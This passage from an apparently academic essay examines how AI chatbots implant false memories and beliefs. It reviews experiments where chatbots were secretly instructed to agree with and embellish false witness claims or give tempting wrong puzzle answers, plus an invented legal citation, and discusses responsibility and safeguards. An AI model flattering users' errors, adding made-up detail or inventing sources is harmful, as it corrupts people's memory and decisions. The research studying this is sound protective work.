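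One group answered these questions on a form, and another in a chat window that followed a fixed script. The last group talked to a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with their answers. If someone said there was a camera, the chatbot told them they were right and added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. The table shows how many of the five false details people then remembered as real.

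| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chat | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

This is stronger evidence of internalised error than the altered lists provide, because a week had passed and nobody had the chatbot in front of them. The chatbot's effect did shrink relative to the group that answered no questions, from about 26 percentage points to 16, because that group made more errors over time.

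The comparison with the written form best shows what the chatbot added. Both groups received the same false suggestions, so the difference of about 15 points in the first test comes from the conversation. But Chan and colleagues planted the original errors, told the chatbot to agree, and used a model from 2024 or earlier. Their experiment therefore shows what agreement and added detail can do to a memory, but not how often someone who talks to a current chatbot about a robbery would form a false memory of it.

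In a later experiment without the misleading questions, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and slipped small pieces of false information into some participants' conversations with a chatbot. This too led to more false memories. People also became less confident about what they had remembered correctly, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. The experiment shows that people accepted the errors, but not whether they kept them, because it tested them straight after the conversation and used a single article with no personal importance to them.

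### Wrong answers to questions people could work out

Witnesses can't replay a robbery to check what a chatbot tells them about it, but people solving a logic puzzle have all the information they need to find an AI's mistake.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In their first study, 121 people answered seven such questions on their own, and 238 were free to consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

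People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with handing over part of a task while still thinking about the result.

Comparing people with and without the chatbot gives a better measure of the harm than the 80 per cent figure, because many who followed a wrong answer might have reached it unaided. People working alone answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly, and people with access to a chatbot primed to be wrong answered 32 per cent correctly. The chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged over everyone with access to it, including those who didn't consult it.

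Shaw and Nave also asked people how confident they were in their answers. The average rating was 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. This is some evidence that people believed what they had copied. But each person gave a single rating for all seven questions, so the ratings don't show how sure anyone was of a particular wrong answer. Nobody had to answer the questions again later without the chatbot. Two more studies brought the total to 1,372 participants. Neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers combined with feedback got rid of the effect.

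People can also protect themselves by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people declined less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so it is unclear whether the same happens with a tool that is usually right. They suggest that the stakes help determine whether advice replaces a person's judgement or only informs it. If so, it would be hard to apply results from puzzles to decisions about medicine, for example.

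### People who distrust the tool, and tools that correct people

Some people do learn to resist a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Jones and colleagues then tested whether it could persuade participants in the fifth.

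Across four experiments, the effect of an assistant's past accuracy depended on whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation. When they did, they went along with the assistant 67 per cent of the time if it had been right before and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. When they didn't, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues regard these two as equally persuasive.

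The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a trial run averaged 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, so people had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the assistant's arguments. That makes the study a good model for questions about unfamiliar subjects but a poor one for the museum's address, because the woman who reads "51st Street" finds out whether it is right when she arrives. Users often get such feedback on addresses but rarely on claims about history, so they might become suitably wary of a chatbot's directions while continuing to trust its historical claims.

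A bare statement of the assistant's answer persuaded people much less than a discussion did. This matters for the comparison with Otto, because the entry in his notebook is more like the bare statement. In another experiment, people accepted advice from AI assistants 83 per cent of the time and from human advisers 65 per cent of the time. Older research found that people sometimes trust computers too little as well as too much, but these results showed no sign of a general distrust of machines.

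Following a tool can help when the tool is right. In Shaw and Nave's study, people answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when the chatbot was accurate, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. Averaged over the questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong, the group with the chatbot scored about 51 per cent, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time left them slightly better off. If they had kept using it in the same way, they would have done better without it only if it was wrong more than about 64 per cent of the time. The result was the opposite with the cell images, because people made almost no errors alone and the AI could only make them worse. Whether following a fallible tool produces more false beliefs or fewer depends heavily on how often people would have been wrong without it.

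Talking to a language model can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which it reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But in Jones and colleagues' own experiments, assistants arguing for true answers did better than those arguing for false ones only when people were already very confident in their position. Models therefore seem able to persuade people of true or false claims, depending on which they argue for.

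### From wrong answers to false beliefs

The researchers in these experiments set the error rate themselves, at 17 per cent for the cell images and 50 per cent for the puzzles, so they did not measure how often today's leading tools get factual questions wrong in ordinary use. Any single error rate for a chatbot would also average over large differences between subjects, such as the one Kalai and colleagues describe between spelling and birthdays.

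An invented example shows how the error rate combines with what users do. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. Users catch 40 per cent of the wrong answers, which leaves 30. They accept 90 per cent of those and shrug off the rest, so they end up with 27 false beliefs:

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.40) × 0.90 = 27

The next table changes one rate at a time, except in its last row. It also counts the true beliefs users gain, assuming they accept correct answers as readily as wrong ones they haven't caught.

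| Case | Wrong answers | Not caught | False beliefs | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 30 | 27 | 855 |
| Error rate falls to 2.5% | 25 | 15 | 13.5 | 877.5 |
| Users catch 70% of errors | 50 | 15 | 13.5 | 855 |
| Users accept only 45% of what they don't catch | 50 | 30 | 13.5 | 427.5 |
| Error rate falls to 1%, but users catch only 10% | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 891 |

Three of these changes halve the number of false beliefs, but they aren't equally good for the user. General distrust prevents 13.5 false beliefs but also more than 400 true ones. Catching more errors doesn't reduce the number of true beliefs if users can tell which answers to reject. The participants who could estimate the AI's error rate but still followed its wrong labels lacked this ability.

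The last row shows why a better tool may help less than expected. The error rate has fallen to a fifth of its original level, but the number of false beliefs has fallen only to about a third, because users have become less watchful. Something similar happened with the cell images. Participants in the second experiment of 2023 made more errors later in the AI phase than earlier, although the AI was equally unreliable throughout.

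The real rate could be much higher than in the invented example, where 54 per cent of wrong answers become beliefs. If users accepted wrong answers as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did after consulting the chatbot, they would accept about 40 out of 50. But those participants were answering trick questions, and some may have typed in the chatbot's answer without believing it.

Not every accepted error lasts. Of the students who had accepted the added word, 54 per cent kept it after losing the tool. At that rate, about 15 of the 27 false beliefs would remain. The 54 per cent comes from a test given after half a minute, so it is only a rough guide to what people remember for longer. If people remember little of what they submit, an error in an essay could also mislead its readers without its author ever having believed it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a small study in which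 83 per cent of people who wrote an essay with a language model couldn't accurately quote from it straight afterwards, though critics have since questioned the study's analysis.

### Separating extended from internalised errors

The test for telling the two kinds of false belief apart is to correct the record secretly, leave the person the tool and see what they do. Risko and colleagues did almost the reverse when they introduced an error into an accurate record and left people with it. The change was accepted by 78 per cent, so most of the students followed the record, as one would expect of an extended belief. When the file was gone, about half still accepted the word, which shows that the error had also entered their own memories.

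The experiments with cell images and robbery interviews supply only the second kind of evidence, because the researchers took the tool away and never offered a corrected version. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments supply neither kind, because participants had the chatbot available when they answered and could have copied wrong answers from the screen.

In a better experiment, researchers would give people an assistant that keeps notes for them over several weeks, with one wrong date among the notes. After the participants had looked up the date a few times, the researchers would divide them into three groups. One group would keep the assistant as it was, another would lose it, and the third would keep it with the date secretly corrected. The researchers would then ask everyone for the date.

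Suppose that, in groups of 100 people, 90 gave the wrong date with the unchanged assistant, 60 gave it after losing the assistant, and 20 gave it despite seeing the corrected note. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 30 people in 100 would have depended on the note alone, and about 20 would have internalised the error so firmly that they trusted their memory over the record. The other 40 would have both remembered the error and relied on the note, since they would keep the wrong date if they lost the assistant but give it up if they saw the corrected note.

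## Knowledge, responsibility and checking

Suppose the woman who asks her chatbot about nearly everything asks where the museum is. The chatbot, which often errs, this time correctly answers "53rd Street", and she goes there. Her belief was true, but it is less clear that she knew where the museum was, since on another day the chatbot might have sent her to 51st Street. If it had, we could also ask whether the mistake was her fault. The extended mind thesis seems to bear on both questions, because people get credit and blame for how they use their minds.

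### When a correct answer is knowledge

According to process reliabilism, a true belief is knowledge if the person formed it by a reliable process, meaning one that yields more true beliefs than false ones. Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, uses thought experiments to argue that this counts too many beliefs as knowledge. In one, Hercules tosses a coin to decide what to believe about the weather, and he is always right only because Zeus changes the weather to match. In another, from the philosopher John Greco, a student picks the correct method for a maths problem on a whim. The method is reliable, but she could just as easily have picked a wrong one, so she doesn't know the answer.

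Virtue reliabilism adds that the belief must be true because of the person's own cognitive ability. For Greco, such an ability belongs to a person's "cognitive character", the stable and reliable dispositions that work together when the person tries to get things right. Palermos calls this cooperation cognitive integration, and thinks it explains how people can know things they couldn't defend. For example, a woman who gets a good look at a cat on the couch believes it is there, but if she glimpses what might be a mouse, she waits for a better look. She may never have thought about how reliable her eyesight is, yet she would notice if something were wrong. Palermos says that as long as the process is reliable, she needs only a lack of doubt.

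The ability that produces knowledge need not be inside the head. In *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard (2018) argues that a phone can become part of its owner's cognitive character if it works with the owner's other abilities the way memory and eyesight work together. What people see prompts memories, and those memories affect where they look next. When sight and memory conflict, people discount one of them or wait for more evidence. If a device is integrated in this way, its owner deserves credit for the true beliefs it helps to produce, which Pritchard calls extended knowledge.

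*Belief forming processes extended* gives a reason to want such a theory. We accept that people gain knowledge from telescopes and microscopes, which is hard for virtue reliabilism to explain if all cognitive abilities lie inside the body. But an astronomer may deserve credit just for choosing and reading the telescope well. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ben Kotzee similarly holds that students who rely on technology earn credit by learning to use it correctly, not by absorbing it into their thinking.

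Suppose the woman's chatbot gets 60 of every 100 addresses right. It produces more true beliefs than false ones, but it would be strange to say she knew the museum's address on that basis, so knowledge must require a much more reliable process. She also fails the test of integration. A wrong address reads just like a right one, and she questions neither, so she wouldn't notice an error until she reached the wrong street. She is in much the same position as the student who picked the right method on a whim.

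The translator who trusts her chatbot on German noun genders has better grounds for her trust. Her tests showed it is reliable on this subject, and a wrong gender would probably clash with the rest of her German. She can plausibly know a noun's gender just by reading the chatbot's answer, even if it often gets contract law wrong.

Checking can also let a user gain knowledge from a poor tool. Suppose the woman compares every address with the website of the place she is visiting, and so catches 38 of the 40 wrong answers. She accepts 60 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so about 97 per cent of the addresses she accepts are correct. However, Pritchard thinks that someone who relies on a device because she has satisfied herself that it is reliable is using it as an instrument, and that her success is due almost entirely to her own, unextended abilities. If so, a tool that often errs can't give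 anyone extended knowledge, because users who don't check its answers don't know, and those who do check them know by their own efforts. The careful-user argument divided people's beliefs in much the same way.

But Pritchard's point seems too strict for the translator. She satisfied herself long ago that the tool gets noun genders right, and she no longer thinks about it. Having checked the tool need not make her treat it as an instrument, just as having an eye test doesn't make people treat their eyes as instruments.

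Otto would have trouble doing what the translator did. According to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup propose that a person must be able to endorse a resource's reliability without relying on that resource. Otto can't use his notebook to establish its own reliability, and his memory is too poor to help. Most people who use AI tools can consult a clinic, a dictionary or a website, so they have less excuse than Otto for never checking.

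Pritchard argues that intellectual virtues, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, can't extend into a device, so someone still has to want to check. He imagines a gadget that questions its owner whenever she jumps to a conclusion. If she came to use it as smoothly as her own second thoughts, it would be part of an extended ability. But a virtue also requires her to care about the truth and to endorse the habit as her own, which the gadget can't do for her. He worries about a child who can instantly look up many facts, and even knows them, but never questions them or uses them to find anything out.

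### Credit for what the tool gets right

Nyholm adds a version of the AlphaGo story in which the man placing the stones hears the moves through a hidden earpiece, so Lee Sedol might think a stronger human player had beaten him. People would presumably stop admiring the man once they learned about the earpiece. Nyholm draws on an account by Hannah Maslen and colleagues, on which praise typically requires special effort, talent, sacrifice or some other excellence, and the man has shown none of these. By this standard, AI truly enhances people's thinking only if it is part of their extended minds and they can deserve praise for what goes on there.

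Kenneth Aizawa's story of two students, recounted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is a harder case for the extended mind thesis. Opie studies hard and scores 92 in an exam. Otis copies the material on to notecards, secretly looks at them during the exam and also scores 92. When the professor questions him, he says that his cards meet the trust-and-glue conditions and are no different from the calculators she allowed. She fails him. Aizawa concludes that a real cognitive capacity requires more than meeting those conditions. But a defender of the thesis can also fail Otis, because the professor wanted to measure what students could do without notes, whether or not the notes were part of their minds.

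A user can also deserve blame for an AI tool's bad work without deserving much praise for its good work. A student who hands in a fine essay written by a chatbot deserves little praise for it, because writing it took no skill on the student's part. If the essay is full of errors, the student still deserves blame for handing it in, because people can be at fault for failing to check.

### Blame for an extended false belief

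Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask when an AI tool changes whether its user is responsible at all. They say moral agents must be able to choose freely, deliberate in the light of moral reasons, and act on those deliberations. A tool can help someone meet these conditions. Riku, one of their invented characters, can't read other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. With a smart helmet that recognises emotions, he becomes responsible for how he responds. Another character, Jari, buys a memory enhancer that sometimes feeds him vivid images of events that never happened. He comes to base his moral decisions on these images, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he can no longer deliberate adequately, which undermines his status as a moral agent.

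This conclusion would be too strong for most people who get a false belief from a tool. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish conditions that exempt people from responsibility, such as serious mental disorder, from excuses, such as a mistake. The man whose assistant recorded the wrong year for his tetanus injection reasons well from a false premise. If he has an excuse, it is that he made a mistake, and whether that excuses him depends on whether he should have known better. Jari is worse off because the false memories have distorted his whole picture of his past.

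Telakivi and colleagues also notice that we naturally count Riku's helmet as part of the agent, but see Jari as an agent whom the technology is obstructing. They defend this by distinguishing what makes up an agent from what makes up a cognitive system. On their view, whatever gives people the capacities of a moral agent belongs to the agent. That may work for agency, but a similar rule for beliefs would be suspiciously convenient. The man's assistant would be part of his mind only when its notes were right, whereas Inga's mistaken memories are as much hers as her accurate ones.

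### A lawyer files an invented citation

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI research tool for a precedent. It gives her a case name, a court, a year and a quotation that fits her argument. She pastes them into her brief and files it, and the other side discovers that the case does not exist.

By the time she filed the brief, she had a false belief on any view, because she had read the answer and accepted it. She is at fault whether or not the tool is part of her mind, because lawyers should make sure that the cases they cite exist. She used the tool carelessly if it is only an instrument. If it is part of her mind, she might call the error an honest slip of memory, but that wouldn't excuse her, since remembering a case is no substitute for looking it up. A colleague who cited a case he remembered from law school without looking it up, and who had merged two real cases into one, would also be at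 fault, even though his mistake lay entirely in his head.

Isaac Record and Boaz Miller reach a similar conclusion about drivers who navigate by smartphone. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argue that people have duties to check throughout their use of technology, especially when the stakes are high, so philosophers should drop automatic trust as a criterion for extension. People do have these duties, but they can still automatically trust something they have a duty to check, as the lawyer did.

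Her fault doesn't clear the company that made the tool, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. If the company told law firms that the tool cited only real cases, it misled her and she has a better excuse. If she looked up a real case and saved the correct citation, but the software changed the year while formatting her brief, most of the fault is the company's. She had made the check that mattered, though a last reading might have caught the change. Telakivi and colleagues think it also matters whether users chose the technology and knew the risks. A law firm that requires its lawyers to use the tool and gives them no time to check its output is also to blame.

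The company can't guarantee every answer. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, points out that an expert can confirm that most instruments are working and so vouch for their readings. Nobody can do this for everything a language model produces, which leaves what the paper calls, borrowing the term, an "epistemic responsibility gap". An expert can still judge a particular answer. The company can therefore answer for the tool's general performance and for what it tells buyers, but the lawyer has to look up this citation.

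The lawyer could easily have found out that the case didn't exist, and she ought to have done so. That is enough to hold her responsible, without the more radical claim that she already knew because her phone could have shown her within minutes. Carter, Clark and Palermos, in a chapter that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses, consider how people's duties depend on what they know. Someone who doesn't know how to perform CPR can't be at fault for not performing it on a stranger. If phones and search engines are part of what people know, their duties expand considerably.

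### A mind that reaches further than the self

Even if the tool were part of the lawyer's mind, it might not be part of her. *Why the Self Does Not Extend* (Harris 2020) starts from a puzzle about personal identity. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both people who wake up remember the original person's life. They can't both be the original person, because they are two different people. Many theories therefore include a condition against branching, under which a later person is the same as an earlier one only if nobody else continues the earlier person's life in the same way.

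Harris applies this condition to Otto. Once Otto relies on his notebook, there is a biological Otto, who reads the notebook, and a hybrid of Otto and the notebook. Both continue the earlier Otto's psychology. The hybrid therefore has a rival, so it isn't Otto, and Otto himself hasn't extended.

But the biological Otto has a rival too, and Harris accepts in a footnote that, on the psychological version of the theory, he isn't the same person as the earlier Otto either. Otto would then have ceased to exist by coming to rely on a notebook. It seems more sensible to conclude that this isn't branching. When a child's brain grows, we don't treat the old part and the larger whole as two people competing to be the child.

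If Harris is right, the beliefs held in a tool might belong to a hybrid, but a court can punish only the human being. This would change little for the lawyer, because she filed the brief and could have looked up the case. She is to blame for not checking, wherever her belief was held.

### Changing a tool without telling its user

Harris doesn't think his conclusion makes tampering harmless. He cites Carter and Palermos, who have considered whether interfering with a person's tools would be personal assault if the self extended into those tools. Harris replies that the hybrid could be the victim even if the human being isn't, and that people may have good reason to care about the hybrid's interests almost as they do about their own.

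On the extended mind thesis, a provider that edits a user's saved note without telling them can change what the user already believes, while one that silently replaces the underlying model mostly changes what users are disposed to believe when they next ask. On the embedded view, neither change affects anyone's mind until they use the tool again.

The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Nyholm quotes, argues that if the mind isn't confined to the skull, there is no difference in principle between altering someone's surroundings and altering their brain, as long as the effect on their thinking is the same. Levy accepts that interventions in the mind are then "ubiquitous". A museum that moves its entrance would be altering the minds of visitors who rely on its signs. A change therefore can't be wrong just because it alters someone's mind. An unannounced edit to a man's medical notes is objectionable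 because he can't notice it, refuse it or undo it.

When a company corrects an error without telling the user, harm from the error can remain. If the company corrects the tetanus note after the nurse has advised against a booster, a message about the correction would give the man a reason to call her. Providers should therefore tell users about any change to their saved information and keep the earlier version for comparison. They needn't ask permission for every technical improvement, because that would be unworkable and would leave many errors in place, but they should warn users before replacing a model that people rely on.

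Some users may need more than a warning before a model is retired. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* describes the reaction when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many said they had lost something that mattered to them, and critics took their complaints as evidence of dangerous dependence. The paper argues that the critics should have treated the complaints as testimony about the loss. Both sides could be right, because a provider may owe a gradual transition even to a user who depends too heavily on its model.

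### Cognitive hygiene

Users also need good habits. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive searching with AI, credits Clark with the concept of extended cognitive hygiene. It describes this as the critical practices by which people make the thinking they hand over to AI contribute to their own thinking instead of degrading it. People should be as discerning about what they let AI do for them as about what they let into their biological minds. The paper distinguishes using AI to find a reference or convert a unit, which leaves judgement with the researcher, from using it to decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

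This fits well with Clark's view that people are hybrid thinkers by nature, since people who can't help thinking with tools can still choose which ones to use. But it doesn't fully protect against error. The lawyer worked out the argument herself and used AI only to find a reference, and the reference was false.

Some evidence supports the underlying worry. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students helped by ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did markedly less to monitor and regulate their own thinking. The same paper cites other work in which AI had small to medium benefits for higher-order thinking, so how students use it probably matters a good deal. Neither finding shows that teaching people cognitive hygiene would prevent false beliefs.

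### Matching trust to the tool

Heersmink and colleagues explain why careful habits are hard to keep up. A chatbot is easy to use and its sentences are easy to understand, which encourages trust. But users can't see exactly what text the developers trained it on, or why it produced a particular answer, so they have little basis for judging whether it deserves that trust. A layperson faced with two experts who disagree can consider their track records, their biases and what other experts think of them. These methods work less well for a language model, whose individual answers even specialists often can't explain.

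A language model's false answers are also intelligible, confident and articulate, so users can easily trust them too much on either of two theories about when to believe a speaker. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to believe an intelligible statement unless they have reason to doubt it, because intelligible statements normally come from a rational source. Other philosophers require positive evidence that a speaker is reliable, but a user might take the model's confident, articulate manner as such evidence.

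Heersmink and colleagues want users to trust a tool in proportion to its trustworthiness. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* includes this idea in a new category, "adaptive extension", for tools that require calibrated trust instead of the automatic trust Otto gives his notebook. To calibrate their trust, people need to be able to tell good answers from bad ones. In March 2023 ChatGPT told one of Heersmink's group that Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. Anyone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 would catch the mistake, but Heersmink and colleagues say that people who know nothing about the topic couldn't. That is too pessimistic, since they also report that a quick web search gave the right date.

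### Which safeguards work

Heersmink and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including links to sources, confidence scores, less human-like chatbots and checking answers against other sources. They argue for these safeguards but don't test them. Earlier experiments are relevant to some of them and to other common suggestions.

| Safeguard | Relevant evidence | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
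| Warning users that the AI can err | Vicente and Matute found fewer errors in two experiments but almost no difference in a third while people were using the AI | Sometimes |
| Practising the task without AI first | Vicente and Matute's participants still followed wrong labels after doing well alone | Little, in that task |
| Showing users whether each answer was right | Jones and colleagues' participants learned to resist an assistant that had always been wrong | Considerably, when feedback is available |
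| Making the chatbot less human-like | A warm tone made no significant difference to how right Cheng and colleagues' participants felt | Doubtful |
| Showing confidence scores | Xiong and colleagues found that models stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong | Only if the scores track accuracy |
| Linking to sources | A reasoned proposal from Heersmink and colleagues | Unknown, and only if users open the links |
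| Checking against another source | A web search corrected the *Mona Lisa* date | Well, if the source is accurate and users do it |

Feedback has the best experimental support, but it didn't stop Shaw and Nave's participants from following wrong answers to puzzles. For many claims, users never get feedback.

Confidence scores may improve. Heersmink and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers could train models to detect their own false outputs. A score based on this detection might be much more informative than generated text such as "I am 90 per cent sure". Developers would still have to show that people take notice of a low score.

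Making chatbots less human-like has a drawback that supporters of the proposal may overlook. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that such design rules assume users are confused, and that they most disadvantage neurodivergent people and others who think well in long, personal exchanges. It also cites experiments in which human-like cues led to excessive trust in some settings but not in others. Given these findings and Cheng and colleagues' result, making chatbots colder is a poor general remedy for false beliefs, although there may be other reasons to prevent companies from simulating affection for profit.

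Checking against another source is the most direct remedy, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Heersmink and colleagues accept that reminders to be vigilant will interrupt the flow of a conversation, which is part of what makes a chatbot useful. Users therefore have to choose what to check, and it makes sense to prioritize answers whose errors would do serious harm and would otherwise stay hidden for a long time. An invented citation is one such error. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes two minutes to look up, the lawyer needs an hour. Software could do part of this by comparing every citation with a court database, which would catch cases that don't exist. She would still have to read the real ones, because a real case may not support the point she cites it for.
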